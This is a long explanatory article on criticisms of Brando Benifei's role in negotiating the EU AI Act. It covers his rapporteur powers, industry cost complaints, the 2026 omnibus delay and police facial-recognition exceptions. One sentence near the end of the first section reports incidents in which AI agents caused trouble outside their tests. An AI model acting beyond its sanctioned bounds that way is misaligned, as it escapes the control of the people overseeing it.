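# Criticisms of Brando Benifei's record on the EU AI Act, and his replies

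## What did Benifei negotiate, and how much of the AI Act is his?

Brando Benifei is an Italian politician of the centre-left Democratic Party who has been a member of the European Parliament since 2014, in the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D). He and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, on the Parliament's behalf. Benifei now chairs the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States and coordinates his group's work on trade, according to the International Institute of Communications' biographical page, *Brando Benifei MEP*. In October 2024, he also became co-chair of the parliamentary group that oversees how the Act works in practice, as Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews.

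Most critics of the AI Act do not mention Benifei. Whether their criticisms apply to him depends on how much of the text he could decide, which is less than one might expect of a negotiator.

### What a rapporteur can and cannot decide

The European Parliament calls the member in charge of a bill its rapporteur. According to the Parliament's own guide, *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, a political group appoints the rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report, speaks for the Parliament on the bill and leads its team in talks with the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Parliament and Council legislate as equals, so neither can pass a law without the other.

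The talks happen in trilogues, which are closed meetings between the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission. The Commission is the EU's executive and writes the first draft of nearly every law. Del Monte (2025) explains in *Understanding trilogue* that the procedure binds the rapporteur tightly. The Parliament adopts a mandate before the talks begin, and its team negotiates from that text. The team includes "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups, so rivals know what the rapporteur is offering. After each meeting, the rapporteur or the committee chair reports back to the committee. Any deal then needs approval from the committee, the full Parliament and the Council.

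The rapporteur still has real power. Members can amend a finished deal, but any amendment that passed would force new talks with the Council, and few want to risk that. In practice they accept or reject the deal as a whole, and the rapporteur has done much to decide what is in it.

Benifei was one of two lead rapporteurs. He acted for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Tudorache acted for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, names twelve shadow rapporteurs from seven political groups, ranging from The Left to the far right. The title page of the joint report (European Parliament, 2023) also lists rapporteurs from three other committees: Eva Maydell for industry, Marcel Kolaja for culture and Axel Voss for legal affairs. Carme Artigas, Spain's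 secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led for the Council in the final negotiations, and Commissioner Thierry Breton represented the Commission.

Outsiders can hardly tell which of these people was responsible for which parts of the text. The Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what negotiators say in a trilogue, and Del Monte cites a judgment in which the EU's court complained about the lack of detailed minutes. The public therefore knows what Benifei argued for in the trilogues mainly from his own and his colleagues' accounts, and negotiators tend to remember their own side's victories. Comparing the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the final law is a better check, since all three are public.

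### What the Act contains

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates and bans a short list of practices. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, or score citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

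High-risk systems rank below the banned ones, and companies may sell them only under strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because people use it in a sensitive area that the Act lists, such as hiring, education or policing. Its provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider also checks it against these requirements in a conformity assessment, which is often a self-assessment. A system in a listed area is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, unless it profiles people.

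Transparency duties apply more widely. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and whoever publishes a deepfake must generally label it. The Act adds no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they have no single use to classify. Their providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. The provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The AI Office, a department of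 the Commission, supervises these providers. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. A year later Benifei and Tudorache presented a draft report that added uses to the high-risk list, according to the news agency Agence Europe (*Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*). The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT.

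The Parliament took longer, and its political groups reached a common position only on 27 April 2023, after months of internal talks and several postponed votes, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. Benifei had therefore already compromised once, with the other parties in the Parliament, before the Council saw the Parliament's demands. The two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with 499 votes for, 28 against and 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue began that evening, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

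Further rounds followed in July, September, October and December. The last one took 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), and ended in a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. On 13 March 2024 the Parliament passed the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Benifei called it "a historic day" (Euronews, 2024). The Council approved the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

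The AI Act applies in stages. The bans took effect after six months and the duties on general-purpose models after twelve. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law that summer, the "AI omnibus", moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What Benifei says he wanted

Benifei's fullest account of his aims is *La costruzione dell'AI Act* ("The construction of the AI Act"), an essay in an Italian law journal, the *BioLaw Journal* (Benifei, 2025). He presents the law as a political project more than a technical one. He argues that Europe had to show it could govern a new technology through fundamental rights, legal certainty and democratic transparency, and so set itself apart both from countries that leave the matter to the market and from states that use technology for control. He traces this programme to a special parliamentary committee on AI in which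 he served. Its 2022 report called for less dependence on technology from outside the EU, fair conditions for small European firms and a ban on practices that conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

He also says he had heard from people whom opaque welfare algorithms had wrongly flagged as fraudsters, from workers whom automated selection had shut out of jobs, and from groups worried about the quiet spread of surveillance. The law, he writes, had to deal with harms that people had already documented, not just anticipate hypothetical scenarios.

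This partly explains the shape of the Act, and it matters for the critics who worry about extreme risks. In the essay, Benifei names misleading content, discriminatory bias and disinformation as the dangers of general-purpose models. He does not mention loss of control over AI systems or AI help with weapons. He did want tougher duties for the most powerful models, but little in the essay suggests that concern about catastrophe was his reason.

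Benifei answers the charge that regulation slows innovation by arguing that clear rules help companies, because a technology needs legal certainty and ethical design for lasting adoption. He points to lighter duties for small firms and to regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out systems under an authority's supervision. The essay gives no figures for any of this, and costs could still be too high even if he is right in principle.

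Benifei also gives the Parliament generous credit in parts of the essay. He writes that it introduced binding requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, but Madiega lists data governance and human oversight among the requirements in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which also included the sandboxes. The Parliament may well have strengthened these parts, since the final law requires every member state to have a sandbox and the proposal only allowed it. The sorting by risk also came from the Commission's text, as Benifei himself acknowledges.

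### What the Parliament won and what it gave up

Some of the Act came from the Parliament. Its negotiators secured a duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, and stricter obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the December deal. In an interview days after the final vote, Benifei claimed two more additions, the ban on emotion recognition at work and the duty to tell workers when an employer uses AI on them (Baccini 2024, *Benifei*).

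On other issues, the Parliament got part of what it had asked for. The starting positions below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the May 2023 committee vote. The one on the AI Office comes from the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the committees' report.

| Subject | Position of the two committees, May 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Complete ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions |
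| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | Ban on systems based on profiling, location or past crimes | Ban only on predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| General-purpose models | Duty on all providers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks | Documentation duties for all, risk reduction only for models with systemic risk |
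| AI Office | Independent EU body | Department of the Commission |

Three of the five rows concern the police and border authorities, where governments had the most to lose. Benifei writes in the essay that the Parliament firmly rejected requests for broad exemptions from the bans. That is fair about the breadth of the exemptions, but it could leave readers unaware of how much the Parliament conceded. He was blunter in the 2024 interview, telling Baccini that the biometric compromise was a victory for the Parliament but "not the position we had voted for". He calls the outcome on the AI Office a first step towards truly integrated governance, which implies that the Parliament got only part of what it wanted.

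It is even harder to say who was responsible for the provision that exempts some systems from the high-risk category. Madiega records that it entered the law at the Parliament's request. But *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's official history of the file, shows that the Council had added a similar provision to its own text in December 2022. Both sides wanted to spare harmless systems, and this was a concession to business that Benifei's own institution requested.

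### Whose law are the critics attacking?

Industry groups say the Act costs European companies too much and slows innovation. Civil-society organisations say it leaves the police too free to use biometric surveillance. People concerned about severe risks from advanced AI say its rules for general-purpose models are too weak.

Some of these complaints apply to Benifei more than others. Companies that object to safety duties for the most powerful models can fairly criticize him, because he championed those duties and, by his own account, held to them while the French developer Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Critics who find the same duties too weak can also fairly criticize him, though it would be more useful for them to ask whether he ever sought stronger ones.

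Campaigners who condemn the police exceptions are defending roughly the ban that the Parliament took into the talks. Benifei accepted the exceptions to get an agreement, which is different from wanting them. He is still accountable for that trade, since he asked the Parliament to vote for the whole package and celebrated when it did.

Benifei is less responsible for some other things critics object to. The Commission's draft already relied on self-assessment for many high-risk systems, so he can be faulted at most for not getting that removed. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported that the rapporteurs for the omnibus were McNamara and the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari. Benifei followed it as a shadow rapporteur.

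He has also moved towards some of the critics since the vote. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an October 2026 interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Uuk named Benifei among the members of the Parliament who now say that recent incidents, in which AI agents caused trouble outside their tests, point to gaps in EU legislation.

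## Does the Act cost European companies too much and slow innovation?

Business groups criticized the AI Act long before any of it applied. Two trade associations have been especially persistent: CCIA Europe, which speaks for large technology companies, and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include manufacturers that build software into their products. They complain that compliance is expensive, that the text is unclear, that the Act overlaps with product-safety law, and that it regulates AI models as well as their uses. Benifei answers some of these complaints much better than others. In his interviews and articles on competitiveness, he responds to newspapers, "Big Tech" and a general "narrative" without naming either association.

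### What the trade associations object to

CCIA Europe came closest to criticising Benifei himself on 11 May 2023, when the Parliament's two lead committees approved the text that he and Tudorache had steered. It complained that the members had abandoned the Act's risk-based structure by greatly extending the bans and the high-risk list. It objected in particular to classing online platforms' recommender systems as high-risk and to adding copyright duties, and it predicted that European developers would lose ground to foreign ones. The final Act leaves recommender systems off the high-risk list but keeps the copyright duties in its rules for general-purpose models.

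The December 2023 deal pleased neither group. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) contains a warning that strict duties on developers of cutting-edge technology would slow innovation, and that companies and talent might leave. In DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said that her members had supported rules based on the uses of AI, and that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had upended this. ("Foundation model" was the usual term for what the Act calls a general-purpose model.)

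It was hardly last-minute, since the Parliament's committees had put duties on foundation models into their text seven months earlier. The objection still has some force, because a developer cannot know everything that customers will do with a model. Benifei's replies on competitiveness barely address it. He comes closest in *European rules an added value also for companies*, Alfieri's article in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, which probably dates from 2024 because it puts the Act's application about two years away. The article reports him as saying that Big Tech disliked some of the rules, such as copyright protection and the labelling of AI-generated content, but that does not explain why the companies are wrong.

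The critics have the stronger case on clarity. CCIA Europe (2024) warned on 2 February that many of the rules "remain unclear" and could slow the roll-out of new applications. Benifei replies that Europe at least has one set of rules. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, written after the Act entered into force, he contrasts this with the United States, where a start-up may face different state laws.

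That is true of the text, but the EU's 27 member states share the job of enforcing it. Kroet and Genovese reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that in September 2025 most of them had still not made clear which authority would supervise companies. Benifei accepts that this is a problem. In October 2025 he asked for a European Digital Authority to centralise enforcement, which he called "a real simplification", according to speeches collected by the German party Partei des Fortschritts.

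### Is the Act to blame for Europe's lag?

The consultancy Publyon interviewed Benifei in the spring of 2024, shortly after the Parliament passed the Act. He said the EU had trailed the United States and China for some time and that the Act "has nothing to do with that". He blamed the level of investment, research and access to data.

The dates support Benifei, because no part of the Act applied before February 2025 and the high-risk rules, which worry manufacturers most, still do not apply. Companies can hold back investment because they expect a law, but that cannot explain a gap that opened years earlier. Industry's own evidence also supports him. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) cites a Stanford University report for the claim that Europe accounts for less than 10% of global AI investment. Benifei also said that the EU could not compete with the US Inflation Reduction Act, which is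 an odd example because that law mainly subsidises clean energy.

He was more careful about the future. He told Publyon that whether the Act would help or hurt competitiveness "depends on what we do next", and he listed supercomputers, a single capital market, more investment and an industrial policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, similarly argues that Europe's credibility as a regulator depends on combining effective governance with an ambitious industrial policy. It accepts that deregulation may bring gains, but warns of profound risks for democratic oversight and strategic autonomy. This argument supports Benifei's wider programme more than it supports the Act, because almost all the measures he thinks would make Europe competitive are outside the law he negotiated.

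The most alarming forecast on the other side is that the Act would cut AI investment by nearly 20%. DIGITALEUROPE repeated it in May 2026, but the figure comes from a July 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. The report came out three months after the Commission's proposal and almost three years before the final law. Lawmakers have since exempted some harmless systems and added duties for general-purpose models, so the forecast is weak evidence about the Act as it stands and could be too high or too low.

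Benifei also points out that the rules bind every company that sells in the European market, wherever it is based. This is correct, and it answers CCIA Europe's claim about foreign competitors, but only for sales inside the EU. It helps a small European firm less, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and a large American company can spread it over far more customers, including those in countries without such rules. A European start-up usually sells at home first, so it pays these costs before it has grown. More than 30 start-up founders and investors made a version of this argument in mid-2025, warning that unclear rules would favour better-funded American companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025).

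Some large non-European companies have said they withhold products from the EU because the rules are unclear. Benifei replied in the Il Sole 24 Ore report that the applications were blocked because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Apple did cite that law when it delayed its AI features in Europe in June 2024. His reply rebuts the claim that the AI Act caused the delay, but a company that has to comply with both laws may not care much which one did.

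His most ambitious claim, also made in his law-journal essay, is that regulation will increase the use of AI. He compares the Act to the CE mark, the label showing that an appliance meets EU safety rules. People buy appliances without worrying about them, he argues, and AI needs the same trust before it can spread widely. This is plausible for hospitals or public authorities, which have a lot to lose from a faulty system. But people have taken up plenty of AI products without such a mark. The real test would be whether high-risk systems spread faster once the requirements apply, and the omnibus has delayed those requirements until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

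### What does compliance cost?

Every cost estimate for high-risk systems is a forecast, since no company has yet had to meet the requirements. The estimates also measure different things, so they are easy to misuse.

*EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the cost at about €29,300 a year per system. DIGITALEUROPE said in 2023 that compliance would cost a company of 50 people around €300,000, and attributed the figure to the study behind the Commission's impact assessment. In May 2026 it said duplicated costs alone would reach up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer.

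| Estimate | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| About €29,300 | One system, per year | 송 |
| About €300,000 | Compliance for a company of 50 people | DIGITALEUROPE, from a study for the Commission |
| Up to €600,000 | Duplicated first-year costs for a "typical" smaller manufacturer | DIGITALEUROPE, from a 2025 industry study |

DIGITALEUROPE used the €600,000 figure to show what the omnibus had saved. It credits the number to a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, an industry body, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. DIGITALEUROPE does not state in its announcement how many products or systems the typical manufacturer has, or how much of the money goes on staff, testing or outside assessors. The figure is also a maximum ("up to"), so it may not reflect the costs of a "typical" manufacturer.

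The company's size also matters a great deal. The EU counts firms with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in annual turnover as small or medium-sized. For a manufacturer with a turnover of €50 million, €600,000 is 1.2% of turnover. For one with a turnover of €5 million, it is 12%, which could easily decide whether the firm builds the product.

DIGITALEUROPE describes a double conformity assessment, one under the AI Act and one under existing safety law. But the Act as passed in 2024 did not require two separate procedures. Manufacturers of regulated products had to include the AI requirements in the assessment that product law already demanded, and they could combine the paperwork. The two sets of requirements can still clash or overlap, and firms may well pay consultants to reconcile them. But some of the €600,000 probably pays for checks that machinery law alone would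 not have required, so dropping those checks would save money by removing a safeguard.

Benifei's usual reply on cost does not answer this complaint. He told Publyon that the conformity assessment "is in most cases a self-assessment", which the negotiators chose in order to spare businesses bureaucracy. That is true for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education. But AI in regulated products, such as machines and medical devices, is high-risk under the Act only if product law already requires an outside body to check the product. The manufacturers DIGITALEUROPE had in mind therefore cannot simply assess themselves.

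Where self-assessment is allowed, it mostly saves the provider the assessor's fee and the waiting time. The provider still has to do all the work needed to meet the requirements.

Benifei accepts that the Act imposes costs. In the Il Sole 24 Ore report he said that companies would need public funds to develop safe and compliant systems, and in his own article he conceded that the European approach "will require more effort, no doubt". This is more convincing than claiming that regulation costs little, but it makes his case depend on subsidies that the Act does not provide.

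### How companies got their delay

On 3 July 2025 the chief executives of 44 large European companies asked the Commission to postpone the Act for two years. The signatories included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, ASML and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. According to SiliconANGLE, they argued that unclear and overlapping rules put leading European companies at risk. The same month, more than 50 organisations, including the digital-rights group Access Now and the consumer federation BEUC, warned against reopening or delaying the law, saying they saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary.

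Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness, gave the companies' request much more weight when he called the Act "a source of uncertainty" on 16 September 2025. His proposal was narrower than theirs, as he wanted to pause only the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. He said that the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications".

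The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. In February DIGITALEUROPE called its proposed delay urgent because technical standards would not be ready. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) urged lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and take more time over the deeper problems, above all the overlap with product law. The complaint about standards is hard to dispute, because standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical steps, and without them a company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

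The governments settled their position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, but a twelve-hour round of talks failed in late April. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) blames the centre-right European People's Party and the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, though Greens/EFA is a rival group. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

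The high-risk rules for sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both delays are shorter than the two years the chief executives had asked for.

Besides changing the date for machinery, the omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules instead. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Some of the costs that DIGITALEUROPE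 counts as eliminated will return if the Commission writes effective safeguards, but if it doesn't, the savings will leave workers less safe.

Almost nobody was satisfied with the outcome. DIGITALEUROPE celebrated the machinery change as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0" but complained that lawmakers had left out medical devices, although the Commission had proposed in December to fix the overlap in that sector. It said that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are smaller firms and that manufacturers no longer choose the EU first to launch devices. By its own account, that decline began before the AI Act's requirements applied to any of them. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that other business associations also wanted more relief for industrial AI.

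EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, argued in *AI Omnibus deal* that the whole deal should be rejected. It argued that the Commission had reopened the law without a proper impact assessment, and that people would go unprotected for longer in areas where authorities already use AI, such as policing and public services. It also feared that companies would learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

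EDRi did credit the negotiators with stopping one of the worst proposals. Providers who decide that their system in a sensitive area is not high-risk must still enter it in a public database, though with less information than before. EDRi found little support in the Parliament for rejecting the deal. Even most of the Greens voted for it, and only The Left opposed it in large numbers.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), a critic from the other direction, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. That seems right about most high-risk systems, whose requirements will be much the same when they finally apply, but it understates the change for machinery.

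### Benifei's part in the omnibus

Benifei followed these negotiations as a shadow rapporteur from 28 January 2026, according to *Brando BENIFEI* on MP of the Week, a site that compiles Parliament data. He declared meetings about the omnibus with Siemens, whose chief executive had signed the July letter, and with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. He also declared meetings with DIGITALEUROPE about AI and trade, and with the European trade union confederation about the AI Act.

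In a plenary debate on 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission's proposal, Benifei supported cutting bureaucracy for small firms and start-ups and giving the AI Office more resources. But he said it was "not acceptable" to deregulate, remove transparency or delay expected measures, and he regretted that the proposal did all three. He argued that Europe needed faster investment, a complete capital market and a common industrial policy. On the same day, the Parliament voted on his report about the institutional side of Draghi's recommendations. He thus shares Draghi's view that a fragmented Europe cannot compete, but rejects the pause that Draghi wanted.

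Seven months later his group, the Socialists and Democrats, backed the final deal on a law that delays the measures by 114 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Benifei probably voted in favour, but these totals don't prove it. There was a respectable reason to support the law, known as the omnibus, because without it the high-risk rules would have taken effect in August 2026 with the standards still missing.

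If he did accept the delay on those grounds, he conceded that the timetable he had negotiated was too optimistic. In Alfieri's paraphrase, he had thought in 2024 that companies would have enough time to prepare if they began adapting early. He would not have conceded that the requirements themselves are wrong, since most of them survived. Machinery is harder for him to defend, because there the critics won a change to the rules as well as the timetable. Supporting the final deal meant accepting that AI in machines should be regulated primarily under machinery law, which is close to what industry had said about overlapping rules.

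The argument about Europe's lag continued after the vote. Twelve days later, on 28 June 2026, La Repubblica published an article that names Benifei, headlined *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* ("If Europe is chasing the US and China, it is not the AI Act's fault"). The headline resembles what he said in his 2024 interview.

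## Did the Act leave police too free to use biometric surveillance?

Civil-society groups criticise the AI Act from the opposite side to industry. Benifei entered the negotiations with Parliament's position, a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the final law lets police use it for three kinds of purpose. Groups that had campaigned for the ban were dismayed, while Benifei welcomed the deal.

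### Three versions of the ban

The Act's term for this technology is "remote biometric identification". Software identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police can use it live or on recordings.

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use by police | Ban with exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with exceptions |
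| Offences that justify a live search for a suspect | 32 types, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent live use | Police may seek authorisation during or after use | No live use | Police must seek authorisation within 24 hours |
| Recorded footage | High-risk rules | Ban, except for targeted searches over serious crimes with a judge's prior approval | High-risk rules, with authorisation in most cases |

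The final law is closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Parliament's position. Both the law and the proposal let the police use biometric surveillance to search for certain victims, prevent serious threats and find suspects. The negotiators halved the list of offences, set a deadline for urgent cases and added a fundamental-rights assessment. But they also widened the exception for terrorist attacks. The Commission's proposal covered only an imminent threat of an attack, while the final text also covers a "genuine and foreseeable" one, which could be much further off. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 omnibus left these rules unchanged.

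The Parliament's ban also covered companies and public bodies other than the police. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, complains in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the final restrictions do not cover them. The group is right about the ban, although EU data protection law separately limits what companies may do with biometric data.

### Looking for a suspect in a railway station

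Suppose police think a man wanted for armed robbery will pass through a railway station, and they want to use software to look for his face in live camera feeds.

Police first need a national law that allows live identification, because the Act leaves each country to decide whether to permit it. Without such a law, the ban applies in full. The offence must also be on the Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. Armed robbery can therefore qualify. Pickpocketing is not on the list, so it does not qualify even if the suspect has done it many times.

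The police must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then send a reasoned request to a judge, or to an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the time, area and people targeted to what is strictly necessary. They might approve a search for this man in this station on Friday and Saturday, but should refuse one for all wanted people in every station until further notice.

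If the judge agrees, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for, though the software still has to scan everyone who walks past. The police must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. They may not take a decision that harms the man legally because of a match alone.

If his train is due in twenty minutes, the police can start before they have authorisation. They must be able to justify the urgency and must request authorisation within 24 hours. They can postpone the registration but not the fundamental-rights assessment. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The Act does not cover an arrest they have already made because of a match, so what happens to it would probably depend on national criminal procedure.

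The rules are much looser when the police search recordings rather than live footage. Any criminal offence can justify a search, including pickpocketing. The police can request authorisation up to 48 hours afterwards, and they need none for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They still may not search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person.

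Early accounts of the December 2023 deal described a stricter rule on recorded footage than the final Act contains. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the day after the talks ended, reported a limit to suspects of serious crime, though without a definition of "serious". Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* gave the same account. The final article on recorded footage does not contain the word "serious", so this limit seems to have disappeared while officials turned the deal into legal text. The German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn called that text an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*, but Benifei still recommended it to the Parliament.

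The rules on searching recordings are also in the high-risk chapter, which the omnibus postponed to December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require police to get authorisation for these searches. They have to follow only national law and the EU's data protection rules for police.

### What the campaigners object to

Amnesty International (2023) warned the negotiators in a letter of 29 November that partial bans would "legitimise rather than limit" the worst practices. After the deal, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said the EU had for the first time taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition. This overstates the law, since the Act itself authorises no police force to use the technology. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* explains that any country can still ban police use completely. But the political worry is reasonable, because a government that wants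 the technology now has a list of purposes that the EU accepts and can present its own law as implementing European rules.

In *EU*, Amnesty International's response to the December deal, its adviser Mher Hakobyan also makes the more basic objection that no safeguards can prevent the harm facial recognition does. He cites Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories. If he is right, the details of authorisation hardly matter. But those places lack the Act's conditions, so while the research shows what police do with the technology when few rules restrain them, it cannot show that the Act's conditions would fail.

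The groups consider searches of recordings just as invasive as live ones. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi, Access Now and others, argues that the Act sets a lower threshold for searching recordings than data protection law does. The Act leaves the data protection directive for police in force, so any stricter test in the directive still applies. Police officers may nevertheless treat the Act's easier test as sufficient, particularly if nobody challenges them.

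The campaigners are largely right about predictive policing. The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime only when the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A system that also uses verifiable facts about past crimes may fall outside the ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also place location-based predictions, such as which streets will have burglaries, outside the ban in principle. The Parliament had wanted to ban these predictions.

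The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent*, which Access Now, EDRi and Amnesty signed, says the Act fails migrants. The coalition is right that the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so border guards may still use AI "lie detectors", and that existing EU migration databases have until 2030 to comply with the Act. But its claim that the high-risk list leaves out biometric identification systems is wrong as a general claim. The list includes remote biometric identification and has a separate entry for AI that identifies people in migration and border control, except for checks of travel documents. The coalition has a stronger case when it says that the list omits tools that forecast migration, which authorities could use to stop people before they reach the border.

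The complaint about secrecy is also accurate. Public authorities must normally register their high-risk systems in a database that anyone can read. Police, migration and border authorities provide less information, and register their systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Police have a fair reason to hide operational details from suspects, but it is harder to see why the public should not know which types of system a police force has bought.

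The national-security exemption could matter more than any of these. The Act does not apply to AI that an authority or a company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Amnesty and other groups warn in a joint analysis that a government could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. The Act still covers a system that the police also use against ordinary crime, but it sets up no procedure for checking whether a claim of national security is genuine. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so Benifei could probably not have kept it fully inside the Act. The groups reply that the EU's court requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case.

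### What Benifei says in reply

Benifei's defence is mostly about what governments wanted. Akin Gump's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023) reports that in September 2023 he named biometric surveillance as one of the two largest disputes left in the talks, and that France and others wanted a national-security exemption. In his law-journal essay, Benifei writes that the Council repeatedly raised the authorities' discretion over security and public order, and that some governments insisted on broad exceptions to the bans.

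Benifei had given campaigners reason to expect more. Patrick Breyer, then a member for the German Pirate Party, reported that Benifei co-hosted an event in the Parliament that ended with several commitments to refuse any deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Benifei may not have made that commitment himself. His co-rapporteur Tudorache had also made a good argument against exceptions. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, he said his liberal group had come to support a ban because exemptions for the police would make control and accountability very difficult.

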